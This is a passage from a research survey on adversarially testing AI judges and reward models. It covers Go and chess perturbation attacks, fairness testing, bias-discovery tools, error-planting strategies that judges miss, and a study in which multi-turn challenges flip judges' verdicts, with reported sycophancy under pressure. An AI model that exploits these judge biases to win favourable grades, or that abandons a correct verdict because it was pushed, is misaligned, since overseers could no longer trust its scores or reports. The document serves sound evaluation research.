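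Much of the guided test's advantage comes from avoiding facts that barely affect the verdict. A case may list dozens of facts, most of them minor, and a random paraphrase usually rewords one of those. The guided test is also more vulnerable to bad paraphrases. A slight change in the meaning of a minor fact should make no difference, but the same change to the decisive fact might justify a different verdict, so checking the paraphrases by hand matters more. If a case counted as flipped when any of its three paraphrases changed the verdict, a single paraphrase may have changed it as rarely as one time in six.

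Fluri and colleagues caution that the classifier is an encoder from 2020 and that the result may not hold for models like GPT-4. The attention weights of most commercial judges are also private. A tester could approximate them by deleting one fact at a time and seeing which deletion changes the verdict most, but that takes one call per fact, which would offset part of the saving on a long case.

### Meaningless stones in Go

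Rotating a chess board cannot change who is winning, so nobody has to check that the two boards are equivalent. Search is harder when equivalence is uncertain. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, they added one or two "meaningless" stones to a position, typically in an area that one player already controlled, and looked for cases where a Go program changed its estimate of who was winning or switched to a losing move.

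Whether a stone is meaningless depends on the position, and the tested programs could judge this better than any person. Lan and colleagues therefore used a stronger program, KataGo with 800 simulations of look-ahead per position, as an examiner. They accepted two positions as equivalent if the same player was to move and the examiner's estimated probability of winning differed by at most 0.1. The extra stones might also mislead the examiner, so they made it consider the move it had rated best before the stones were added.

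Write v for the tested program's estimate and V for the examiner's, with s the original position and s′ the altered one. An attack on the program's estimate succeeded if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5.

A search succeeded only if the program was about right on the original position and badly wrong on the altered one. Since the examiner's two estimates differ by at most 0.1, the program's own two estimates differ by at least 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25 in every success. Each success thus violates a consistency check with a tolerance just below 0.25, as long as the examiner is right that the stones don't matter.

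After some initial filtering, each game offered about 600,000 altered positions. Running the tested network on one of them is cheap, but each call to the examiner takes 800 simulations. Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts to avoid most of those calls. They worked backwards from the end of the game, because a stone that matters late in the game would probably have mattered earlier too, and they could cross it off for all earlier positions. They also noticed that a successful attack requires

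|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

This inequality uses the examiner's estimate for the original position, which was already available. If the tested program's estimate for the altered position is within 0.4 of that estimate, the attack cannot have succeeded, so the examiner is not needed. This filter removed more than 99% of the candidates and, unlike the backward rule, cannot discard a real success.

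The shortcuts made the search between 14 and 232 times faster than brute force, and more than 100 times faster in 11 of 16 combinations of program and type of attack. The speedup was smallest against the program CGI, whose estimates failed after about 40 positions, so there was little work to save. The speedup was largest in the hardest attack on KataGo's choice of moves, which took about 232,000 calls to the tested network per game but only 707 calls to the examiner.

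These speed-ups are not comparable with the ninefold figure from chess, because they measure only savings in verification. Lan and colleagues calculated them by assuming that brute force would also send every position seen by the tested program to the examiner. Both methods call the tested program the same number of times, so the number of violations found per call does not rise. For an AI judge, verification may well take the most work, because a person may have to confirm that a paraphrase has kept its meaning. The same ordering would reduce that work: the tester can run the judge on unchecked paraphrases first, and ask people to read only those that produced a large contradiction.

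More look-ahead made failures harder to find. With two added stones, the attack on KataGo's estimates succeeded in all 19 games tested when the program used its network alone, and took about 1,000 calls on average. With 50 simulations per move, it succeeded in 11 of the 19 and took about 76,000 calls. Failures were also rarer in one-sided games. In 20 games that Lan and colleagues generated between KataGo and a much weaker version of itself, adding a single stone never made the network choose a losing move. Similarly, when the order of two answers changes, AI judges reverse their verdicts more often if the answers are similar in quality.

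Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples found. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and reached the same conclusion about the rest after more thought and discussion.

The examples also showed that many attacks worked because the network, which receives the recent moves as well as the board, relied too heavily on the last move. Averaging its choice of move with the choice it made when the recent moves came in a different order cut the attacks' success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. So a large share of the failures had the same cause. A random sample of failures might have led to the same diagnosis, but Lan and colleagues would have had to collect them first.

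### Directed tests for discrimination

Software engineers had compared random and directed search several years earlier, when testing whether classifiers discriminate. They checked whether a classifier made the same decision for two people who differed only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced Themis, a tool that generates such pairs at random, in *Fairness Testing* (2017). They used it to test 20 software systems, 12 of which came from earlier work that had tried to avoid discrimination. Themis measures how often a system discriminates across its whole range of inputs, but it is less suited to finding examples of discrimination when they are concentrated in a few parts of that range.

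*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) addresses this with a tool called Aequitas, which works in two phases. It first samples inputs at random until it finds some that produce discrimination. It then searches near them by changing one unprotected attribute at a time, usually by one unit. If the classifier treats a man and a woman differently when both are 40 and work 38 hours a week, the tool might next try the same pair at 41. More elaborate versions learn which attributes and directions of change keep producing discrimination, and try those more often.

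The method relies on failures clustering together. Udeshi and colleagues expect this because most classifiers are fairly smooth, so small changes to an input rarely change the output. If a man and a woman receive very different scores at age 40, the two scores will probably still be far apart at 41. In their tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

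That percentage is a poor measure of how many separate problems the tool found, because the same applicant at ages 40, 41 and 42 counts three times. The first phase is ordinary random probing, so it may find no discriminatory inputs when they are very rare, and the second phase then has no starting point. The evolutionary search in chess did not have this weakness, since it could start from small differences and work towards larger ones.

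Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, compared a guided method with Themis. For each input, they fitted a small decision tree that approximated the classifier's behaviour nearby. They then reversed one condition in the tree at a time, such as "income above 30,000", and generated an input that satisfied the new set of conditions. When an input revealed discrimination, they reversed conditions that had little influence on the decision, to stay close to that input. Otherwise they reversed influential conditions, to reach untested parts of the input space. They chose starting points from different clusters of the training data so that the search would begin in several regions.

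This produced 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis. When Agarwal and colleagues switched off the part that explores around known failures, the success rate dropped from 43.9% to 25.2% with a limit of 1,000 tests. Exploring near known failures therefore accounted for a good part of the success, but the method still did fairly well without it by spreading its tests systematically.

According to a survey also called *Fairness Testing* (2022), later tools mostly kept the two phases and improved how each one chooses its next input. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes a tool that uses the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each attribute would affect the output. The tool can therefore choose which changes to try separately for each input, whereas Aequitas learns a single set of preferences for all inputs. Using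 gradients requires access to the network itself, as the legal test did.

Success rates also depend on whether the classifier has been retrained on earlier failures. In *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), researchers retrained classifiers on the discriminatory examples that an evolutionary search had found. More than 97% of those examples no longer produced discrimination, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained classifiers, its success rate was 56% lower on average and 94% lower in the most extreme case. The search still found some discriminatory examples, so fixing the known failures had not removed all the others.

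### What sets the multiplier

The ratios range from 0.6 to 10 in the chess table, and one of the fairness tools has a ratio of 3.72. Much of this variation comes from how common violations are. If random probing finds violations at rate p, search can do at most 1/p times as well, because its success rate cannot exceed 100%. The maximum possible ratio was 6.7 for chess differences above 0.05, where p was 15%, and 2,000 for differences above 0.5.

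A higher tolerance and a stronger judge affect the multiplier in the same way, since both make violations rarer. When Fluri and colleagues raised Leela's look-ahead from 1 node to 3,200, the share of recommended moves that shifted its evaluation by more than 0.05 fell from 53.9% to 6.5%, a factor of eight. The share that shifted it by more than 0.25 fell from 11.2% to 0.03%, a factor of more than 300. Random tests of a strong judge will therefore find mostly trivial discrepancies, and search can help most with finding serious ones. Search may still find few of them, because its success rate also falls as violations become rarer, as it did after retraining in the fairness tests. The multiplier grows only if the random rate falls faster than the search rate.

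Clustering and budget also affect how many more violations a search finds, and their effects interact. Suppose one input in 1,000 produces a violation, and 30% of the inputs close to a violation produce one too. A two-phase search samples at random until it finds a violation, then uses the rest of its budget on nearby inputs.

| Pairs tested | Expected violations, random | Expected violations, search | Chance that search finds none |
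|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 111 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,701 | below 0.01% |

The ratio rises from 15 to 270 as the budget grows, with the same judge and method. With a small budget, most searches end before finding a violation to exploit, and the average depends on the few that found one early by chance. If violations did not cluster at all, the second phase would do no better than the first, and the ratio would be 1 at every budget.

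Access to the judge's internals helps most at the start, because it can lead the tester to a violation without a long random phase. In the legal test, the attention weights immediately identified the decisive fact. A graded objective has a similar effect, because the search can make progress before it finds any violation.

The model also shows why raw counts can mislead. With 10,000 pairs, the search finds about 2,700 violations, but all of them surround a single input and may have one cause. The random sample finds only about ten, but if the judge has many separate weaknesses, each violation could have a different cause. Random probing could then have ten times the yield (the number of distinct, confirmed violations for a given number of calls), even though search finds 270 times as many violations. Testers can reduce this problem by restarting from new random inputs after each find, or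 by giving less credit to inputs that resemble earlier finds. Both options lower the raw count, and restarting also means repeating the random phase each time.

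## Searching for new kinds of test

A search over single inputs keeps the kind of test fixed. It can find the essay whose score changes most after a paraphrase, but it won't discover that the judge rewards impressive statistics unless someone has already written a recipe for adding them. A tester can also search over the recipes themselves. For a candidate such as "make the answer more formal", the tester measures how often it causes wrong or contradictory verdicts across many inputs. A recipe that causes such verdicts on hundreds of inputs shows a general weakness, but evaluating even one candidate takes a batch of calls.

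### What a fixed library covers

Instead of searching for new kinds of test, developers can list them in advance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research organisation RAND that takes this approach. Some of its tests change an answer's layout, paraphrase the answer, lengthen or shorten it, or resubmit it unchanged. Others rewrite the answer so that the correct label flips, or generate answers that deserve each score on a scale. A language model produces the test cases, and people can review them before they are given to the judge.

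Dev and colleagues tried the library on four judges and four benchmarks, with only about ten items per test to limit costs. Pass rates from so few items are imprecise, and the Wilson interval around a 50% pass rate on ten items runs from 24% to 76%. The tests also compare each verdict with an expected label rather than the judge's own earlier verdict, so a judge that makes the same mistake before and after a change fails despite being consistent. The pass rates are therefore not violation rates. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges passed between 35% and 52.5% of the layout tests on average, but they passed only 37.5% of the tests that left the text unchanged, so layout can't explain most of the failures on the layout tests.

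A longer list covers more, but it is still limited to what people have already thought of. *LLMORPH*, a tool for testing language models on ordinary tasks, draws on a search of 1,024 papers that found 191 different recipes (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026). Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of them and ran about 561,000 tests, of which 18% failed on average. When they checked 937 failures by hand, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the recipe and the task, so a recipe that suits one task may be nearly useless on another.

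### Learning recipes from a judge's errors

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, turn a judge's mistakes into new recipes. They look for biases, which are tendencies to favour answers for features that don't make them better. Their method, BiasScope, starts with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. It also needs two sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Lai and colleagues used the 2,985 pairs in a benchmark called RewardBench to discover biases and the 620 pairs in JudgeBench to validate them. Each round has five steps:

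1. **Perturb.** A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in every RewardBench pair to display a bias drawn at random from the library. The rewritten answer should still be the worse one.
2. **Collect mistakes.** The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice. The method keeps the pairs on which it chose wrongly.
3. **Ask for more explanation.** The judge elaborates on its faulty reasoning, which may reveal more about what swayed it.
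4. **Propose biases.** The teacher reads the mistakes and explanations, names the biases that could account for them, merges similar ones and drops any already in the library.
5. **Validate.** The teacher rewrites the worse answer in every JudgeBench pair to display one candidate bias, and the judge compares the pairs again.

Write Err(D) for the share of pairs in D on which the judge picks the worse answer, and D_b for the same pairs after rewriting with bias b. The candidate joins the library if

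Err(D_b) > Err(D).

The next round can use the new biases to provoke further mistakes. The process stops when a round adds nothing, or after four rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the rounds added nine biases, then four, one and none. The additions included preferences for elaboration, formatting and numbers. Asking for more explanation added only a few biases. Without it, the method found 25 instead of 27 in one judge and 43 instead of 48 in another.

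Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven small open models and validated between 14 and 48 biases per judge. On average, these biases raised the judges' error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, from 42.5% to 49.4%. Stronger models tended to have fewer biases. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the method found 48 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion model and 19 in the 14-billion one. But the biases raised the largest model's error rate by 10.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the smallest. The smallest model was already wrong on 48.6% of pairs, close to the rate expected from guessing, so it had less accuracy to lose.

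The method needs many calls. For Qwen3-8B, four rounds of discovery took about 12,000 verdicts, and measuring the baseline and the 14 successful candidates took another 11,000. That is more than 1,600 verdicts per bias, not counting rejected candidates, the extra explanations or the teacher's rewriting. Lai and colleagues used small open models because running the full process on commercial ones would have cost too much.

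### How much the bias counts mean

The validation rule accepts any rise in the error rate, however small. One of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases, "moral licensing", passed with a rise of 0.4 points, which is two or three pairs out of 620. The judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs varied by 0.5 points between rounds, so a candidate with no real effect would often pass. The evidence is stronger for 12 of the 14, which raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points. Some of the 14 overlap, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias", or "action bias" and "actionable information bias".

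The count also depends on the teacher and the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, BiasScope found 29 biases with its usual teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On another benchmark, using all the data instead of a quarter of it raised the count in a single round from 12 to 27 for one judge, and by smaller amounts for two others. Counts are therefore comparable across judges only if the teacher and data are the same. The starting library seems to matter less. When Lai and colleagues started with five social biases, such as racial and gender stereotypes, one round still found preferences for length, complexity and detail, but almost no social biases.

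The average rise of 6.9 points probably overestimates the effect on new material, because the same JudgeBench pairs were used to select the biases and to measure them. Some rewrites also turned a wrong answer into a right one, so a judge that chose it made no mistake. In a sample of rewritten pairs, the two answers agreed in 8.5% of cases, up from 6.6% before rewriting, so such corrections could account for up to about two points of the rise.

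Length may explain much of the rest. In a separate test on RewardBench, rewriting answers raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points on average, but by only 2 points after Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. They conclude that length is not the only cause, because answers rewritten purely to be longer caused no extra errors after the same cut. Cutting an answer also removes whatever the teacher added near the end, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of the added content.

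Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten biases found in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. They made ten biased variants of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. After human review, 1,178 remained. The table shows the error rates of five larger models. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
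|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

The average rise is 25.9 points, so cases built from a tiny model's biases are also difficult for much larger ones. The biases don't account for all of the rise, because keeping only the variants that fooled Qwen3-32B also selects pairs that were already hard, and the comparison is with all 620 original pairs, including easy ones.

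### Verdicts that nobody can verify

BiasScope needs an answer key twice, first to identify the judge's mistakes and then to count them during validation. It therefore can't run as designed on verdicts that nobody can verify, such as long-range forecasts.

A tester could instead find biases on questions with known answers, then check for the same biases on questions whose answers can't be verified. Suppose a judge prefers forecast A to forecast B, but prefers B after a rewrite makes it more elaborate without adding evidence or reasoning. The two verdicts contradict each other, whichever forecast is better. The search loop could also look for these reversals instead of mistakes, which would remove the need for an answer key. Lai and colleagues did not test either option. Both depend on the rewrite adding nothing of value, which is harder to establish when nobody can say what a good answer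 looks like. Reusing known biases would also miss any that appear only on the unverifiable questions.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found candidate biases without an answer key or a starting list of biases. They collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a small network to break the differences between paired answers into 32 recurring features. A language model described each feature in words. For 18 of the 32 features, the description also fit new pairs.

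All three judges tended to prefer answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer ones that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. In a separate analysis of legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured formal processes over self-help, such as lawsuits or surveillance equipment, about 16 percentage points more than Reddit users did.

The judge can differ from human taste without being wrong, and on legal questions it may well be right. The features also explain only a small part of the verdicts. Given one pair where the judge chose the first answer and one where it chose the second, a predictor using the features would tell them apart 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A feature may also predict verdicts only because it tends to occur alongside something else that influences the judge.

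To find out, a tester has to change the feature and see whether the verdict changes too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them with counterfactual tests of this kind. Six explanations remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Each could serve as a recipe for a test, since padding or grand wording alone arguably should not raise a score.

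### Deriving recipes from the judge's specification

SANE, Ludwick and Hsiao's system, writes its recipes without an answer key or any verdicts. It starts from six requirements that any scoring judge should meet. Monotonicity means that more of the measured quality should not lower the score. Subadditivity limits the score of a combined text by the scores of its parts, and dynamic range concerns how much of the scale the judge uses. The other three are robustness to irrelevant changes, repeatability and calibration.

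An AI agent reads the judge's specification, its code and some sample inputs. It lists the capabilities the judge needs, works out how the requirements apply to each, and writes recipes for testing them. For a toxicity judge, one capability is recognising insults that contain no swear words, and applying monotonicity to it gives the belittling-sentence recipe described earlier. The agent then applies each recipe to sample texts to produce test cases.

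A test case can be faulty in three ways, so Ludwick and Hsiao define three conditions for a valid one:

- A: the recipe and its expected effect fit what the judge is meant to measure.
- Z: the new text really makes the change that the recipe describes.
- I: the expected effect applies to this particular text.

A case is valid (J) only if all three hold. The probability that a randomly chosen case is valid is therefore

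Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z),

where the second factor is the probability of Z given A, and the third is the probability of I given both. Suppose a recipe for a concision judge says to add unnecessary detail and expects a lower score. A fails if the judge is actually meant to measure coverage. Z fails if the model only rewords the text. I fails if, say, the original already has the lowest possible score and so can't fall further.

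Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on five judges, which scored faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both systems, without human review. Three GPT-5.2 votes decided whether each condition held.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Pr(Z given A) | 0.708 | 0.860 |
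| Pr(I given A and Z) | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Pr(J) | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Candidate recipes, counted for each judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE's recipes fit the judges more often, but the model had more trouble carrying them out, and the two effects roughly cancel. SANE's advantage comes from writing more recipes. It produced 3.7 times as many validated test families as the harness. A test family is a recipe together with its cases, and it is validated if at least six of ten sampled cases are valid. Ludwick and Hsiao also report 108 distinct fitting recipes for SANE and 7 for the harness, but this exaggerates the difference because the harness applies the same recipes to several judges. The figures are 108 and 25 when recipes are counted separately for each judge.

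SANE found 3.1 times as many faulty families as the harness, but it tried 3.8 times as many candidate recipes, so it found slightly fewer per recipe. When Ludwick and Hsiao required all ten sampled cases to be valid, SANE's lead shrank to 22 validated families against 14, and 8 faulty families against 7. SANE had a clearer advantage in coverage, finding faults in all five judges, while the harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity judges. Running a fixed set of recipes on more texts may not reveal a weakness that none of them targets.

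Some of the faults in both columns may be noise, because each judge scored each text only once and one violation was enough to count a family as revealing a fault. The tolerance should absorb most random variation, but if 5% of valid cases exceeded it by chance, 40% of families with ten valid cases would appear to reveal a fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is also the share of SANE's validated families that revealed one.

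The strongest evidence that SANE's tests measure something important comes from ranking judges. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked eleven models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well their scores matched human labels on a separate benchmark. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. SANE had 165 valid cases for this test and the harness only 55, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Most models had similarly high pass rates on the harness, and with 55 cases, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of about four points, so chance could change the order of closely ranked models. The result also covers only one of the five criteria.

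SANE generates tests from a specification and does not optimise against verdicts. It does not generate more recipes like those that expose many faults, or make a recipe harder when it exposes none. It therefore widens the set of recipes but is not adversarial search.

### Evolving combinations of text changes

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, did optimise against measured failures, using existing recipes. They had 240 recipes, based on 42 ways of changing a text, such as deleting characters or substituting synonyms. Combining up to four recipes in one test gives more than 130 million possibilities, even if order is ignored. They looked for a small group of tests that would cause many failures with little computation.

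The models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, were classifying the sentiment of texts and summarising them, not acting as judges. Each recipe required the model's output either to stay the same or to change in some way, and a test failed if the output didn't meet that requirement. Sentiment classification resembles judging because the model returns a label that a harmless edit shouldn't change.

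Each candidate in the search was a group of 3 to 30 tests. The evolutionary algorithms kept a population of 100 groups, exchanged tests between good groups, and made random changes such as adding a test or splitting a combination in two. Hyun and colleagues scored each group by running its tests on 50 texts drawn from a pool of 600.

The simplest score would be the failure rate, but this rewards tests that make the text unreadable. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts, as estimated by a language-encoding model:

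weighted failure score = failure rate × similarity.

In their example, a mild change causes failures on 33% of texts and has a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. A drastic change causes failures on 68% but has a similarity of 0.11, for a score of 0.07. The weighting lowers the scores of bad tests but doesn't rule them out. A change that causes failures on 90% of texts with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45, more than a perfectly faithful change that causes failures on 40%. Adding a single "not" can also reverse a sentence's meaning while barely lowering its measured similarity to the original.

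One of the four algorithms minimised a single figure that gave equal weight to one minus the failure score and to the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). The other three looked for a range of trade-offs between failures and tokens. Hyun and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times on each model and task, and all four did better than random search in every case. The effect was large in 13 of the 16 comparisons and medium in the other three. By the usual convention, "large" means that a result from the algorithm beats one from random search at least 71% of the time, by any margin, so it does not show how many more failures the algorithm found.

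The comparison may also favour the evolutionary algorithms. According to the published pseudocode, random search kept the group with the highest failure score and ignored cost, while the other algorithms used both. Some of their advantage could therefore come from choosing groups with lower cost.

An algorithm called MOEA/D, which splits a problem with several goals into many simpler ones, gave the best results. It took 12 to 18 hours per run on the sentiment task, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the others, and nearly ten times as long as the others on summarisation. The algorithm that minimised a single figure did nearly as well as MOEA/D in three of the four combinations of model and task. Every algorithm used roughly 3.5 million tokens per run.

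The best groups used a few simple changes. Replacing letters with digits ("meet" becomes "m33t"), adding random words and substituting synonyms appeared among the best groups for both models and both tasks. Only about a third of the tests in the evolved groups combined several changes. For these targets, a short list of strong tests might have done nearly as well as the search, although nobody would have known in advance which tests to include.

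### What each method adapts to

| Method | Adapts to | Needs correct answers | Writes new recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasScope (Lai and colleagues) | The judge's errors | Yes | Yes |
| SANE (Ludwick and Hsiao) | The judge's specification | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary selection (Hyun and colleagues) | Measured failure rates | No | No, it combines existing ones |

Each method can miss some inconsistencies because of the information it relies on. BiasScope depends on the judge's explanations, which may not reflect what affected its verdict, and on a teacher that can put the cause into words. SANE is unlikely to test for a quirk unrelated to the specification or the six requirements. Evolutionary selection can find an unexpected combination of changes, but not a kind of change missing from its starting set.

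A tester could combine the methods by using SANE to write recipes for a judge whose verdicts nobody can check, then using an evolutionary search to favour the recipes that produce the most contradictions. None of the three papers does this. The tester would have to measure the chosen recipes on fresh inputs, because recipes selected for their success on one set of inputs will look better on that set than they really are.

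In *Learning Strategies to Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) planted errors in sound mathematical proofs, so they knew the right verdict without labeling anything. They derived general strategies for planting errors from the attempts that the judge missed and those it caught, then tested them on new proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.5 times as likely to miss errors planted using these strategies as errors planted without them, and Claude Opus 5 was 3.5 times as likely.

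## Adaptive pressure on frontier judges

The searches described so far change the material the judge evaluates. A tester can also keep the material fixed, dispute the judge's verdict and see whether the judge changes it. *Jagged Judges* (Zhao, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI this way. The study, from Meta, came out in August, and all nine models now have successors.

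Across 14 tasks, the judges decided whether chatbot replies were safe, whether texts were toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a passage, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. Each task had a version with two labels and a version with a five-point scale. A verdict counts as flipped if the label switches or the score moves by at least two points.

### From repetition to argument

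The mildest probes are mechanical and add no information. The judge evaluates the same item ten times at temperature zero, then ten more times with a different string of random characters in its instructions each time. It also receives two opposing arguments about the item in both orders.

The next level has four scripted challenges, which range from a request to reconsider to a claim that several reviewers disagree. Zhao and colleagues repeated each one for ten turns. In a fifth condition, they put the four in random order.

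In the adaptive test, a second model read the item and the conversation so far, then wrote the next challenge, for up to ten turns. GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok-4.1 Reasoning each challenged every judge, including themselves. GPT-5 read the replies and recorded the judge's current verdict. One person checked 100 of these transcripts, and Zhao and colleagues report high agreement but give no figure.

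The shuffled challenges resemble random probing because their order doesn't depend on the judge's replies. The adaptive test is an adversarial search, but it searches over arguments instead of inputs.

Most judges today return one verdict and receive no objections, so the mechanical probes are the most relevant to them. Zhao and colleagues give automated moderation appeals as a setting where a judge might have to respond to objections.

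### What the headline rates count

Zhao and colleagues report that verdicts change in 2% to 9% of cases under mechanical probes, 25% to 71% under scripted challenges and 62% to 91% under the adaptive challenge. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the first is across judges and the other two are across tasks. The 25% to 71% range also corresponds only to the strongest scripted challenge on two-label tasks. The table allows a direct comparison by averaging the rates for each probe over the nine judges.

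| Probe | Average over 14 tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical probes | 5% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Three weaker scripted challenges | 21% | 2% | 47% |
| Strongest scripted challenge | 44% | 19% | 71% |
| Scripted challenges in random order | 34% | 16% | 64% |
| Adaptive challenge | 73% | 62% | 91% |

The last row seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that judges still held about 50% of their verdicts after ten turns of adaptive challenge. The results differ because the table counts an item as flipped if at least one of the three challengers succeeded. They say so when describing a control experiment, but elsewhere they say that the measurement averages over the three.

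Weighted by the number of judges, GPT-5.4 changed about 65% of verdicts, Claude 4.6 Opus 51% and Grok-4.1 Reasoning 36%. The average is 51%, which fits the turn-ten result. The 73% figure must be the share of verdicts that at least one challenger changed, because no single challenger reached it. If the three had succeeded independently, that share would have been 89%, so they must have tended to change the same verdicts.

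A single adaptive challenger therefore changes about half of all verdicts in ten turns, compared with 34% for the scripted challenges in random order. The adaptive rate is about 1.5 times the scripted rate, a much smaller advantage than the headline ranges suggest. Adapting may not account for all of that advantage, because the adaptive challenger also writes a new argument each turn, while the scripts reuse stored ones. Isolating the effect of adapting would require a challenger that writes ten new arguments without seeing the judge's replies, which Zhao and colleagues did not include.

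The number of flipped verdicts also depends on the budget. On the first turn, the strongest scripted challenge changed about 27% of verdicts and the adaptive one about 20%. The script's flip rate stopped rising after about four turns, while the adaptive challenger's kept rising until the tenth. For 100 items, one turn of the script requires 100 replies from the judge and flips about 27 verdicts, while three adaptive challengers require up to 3,000 replies and flip about 73. The script produces far more flips per reply, but the two methods flip partly different verdicts. The rank correlation between the items that flip under adaptive pressure and those that flip under any of the scripted conditions is only 0.33 to 0.40.

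### Steady when repeated, easy to move

Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest judge under mechanical probes, changing 2% of its verdicts. But Zhao and colleagues rank it the fourth easiest to move under sustained pressure, at 44%. The other judges show a similar pattern.

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed under mechanical probes | Changed under ten-turn challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Off | 1.8% | 49% |
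| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.2% | 41% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Off | 3.5% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 4.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 5.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.4% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 7.2% | 20% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 9.6% | 19% |

The last column averages the scripted and adaptive challenges and counts a success by any adaptive challenger, which probably explains why Opus is at 49% here rather than 44%. The rank correlation between the two columns of rates is about −0.78. In this group, judges with lower noise floors tended to change their verdicts more often when challenged, so a low noise floor is not a sign that a judge will stand by its verdicts.

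Reasoning may explain much of this. The judgments of the three judges that reasoned before answering were the least repeatable and the hardest to change. The two versions of Grok-4.1 differ in the same direction. Opus was tested with extended thinking off, so its result may not hold with extended thinking on.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested the effect of reasoning directly. They pressed models over three turns to accept wrong answers, and ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning and with the maximum amount. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 19.2% of the hardest logic puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna on 12.5%. Neither gave in on any puzzle or system of equations when using maximum reasoning. Reasoning helped less on questions with no checkable answer. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the personal choice the user preferred about 90%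 of the time in both settings.

### Borderline items and the unfiltered control

Zhao and colleagues chose most of their items because judges were likely to waver on them, which should raise the flip rates. To measure by how much, they repeated one task, a two-label safety judgment, on 100 items drawn at random from the same dataset. The strongest scripted challenge changed 16.3% of verdicts on the random items, compared with 29.0% on the selected ones. Flip rates in the other scripted conditions were 5.3 to 8.6 percentage points lower on the random items.

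The adaptive rate was nearly the same on the random items (70.3%) and the selected ones (69.7%), so adaptive pressure evidently works on ordinary items too, at least on this task. But with 100 items in each sample, chance could hide a real difference of several points. Both figures also count success by any of the three challengers, so the rate for a single challenger may still be lower on the random items.

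Some of the changes in verdict come from items that people also find hard. On the two-label version of the same task, the strongest scripted challenge changed 37.0% of verdicts on items where human annotators had disagreed, and 26.6% where they had been unanimous.

### Whether a changed verdict is a contradiction

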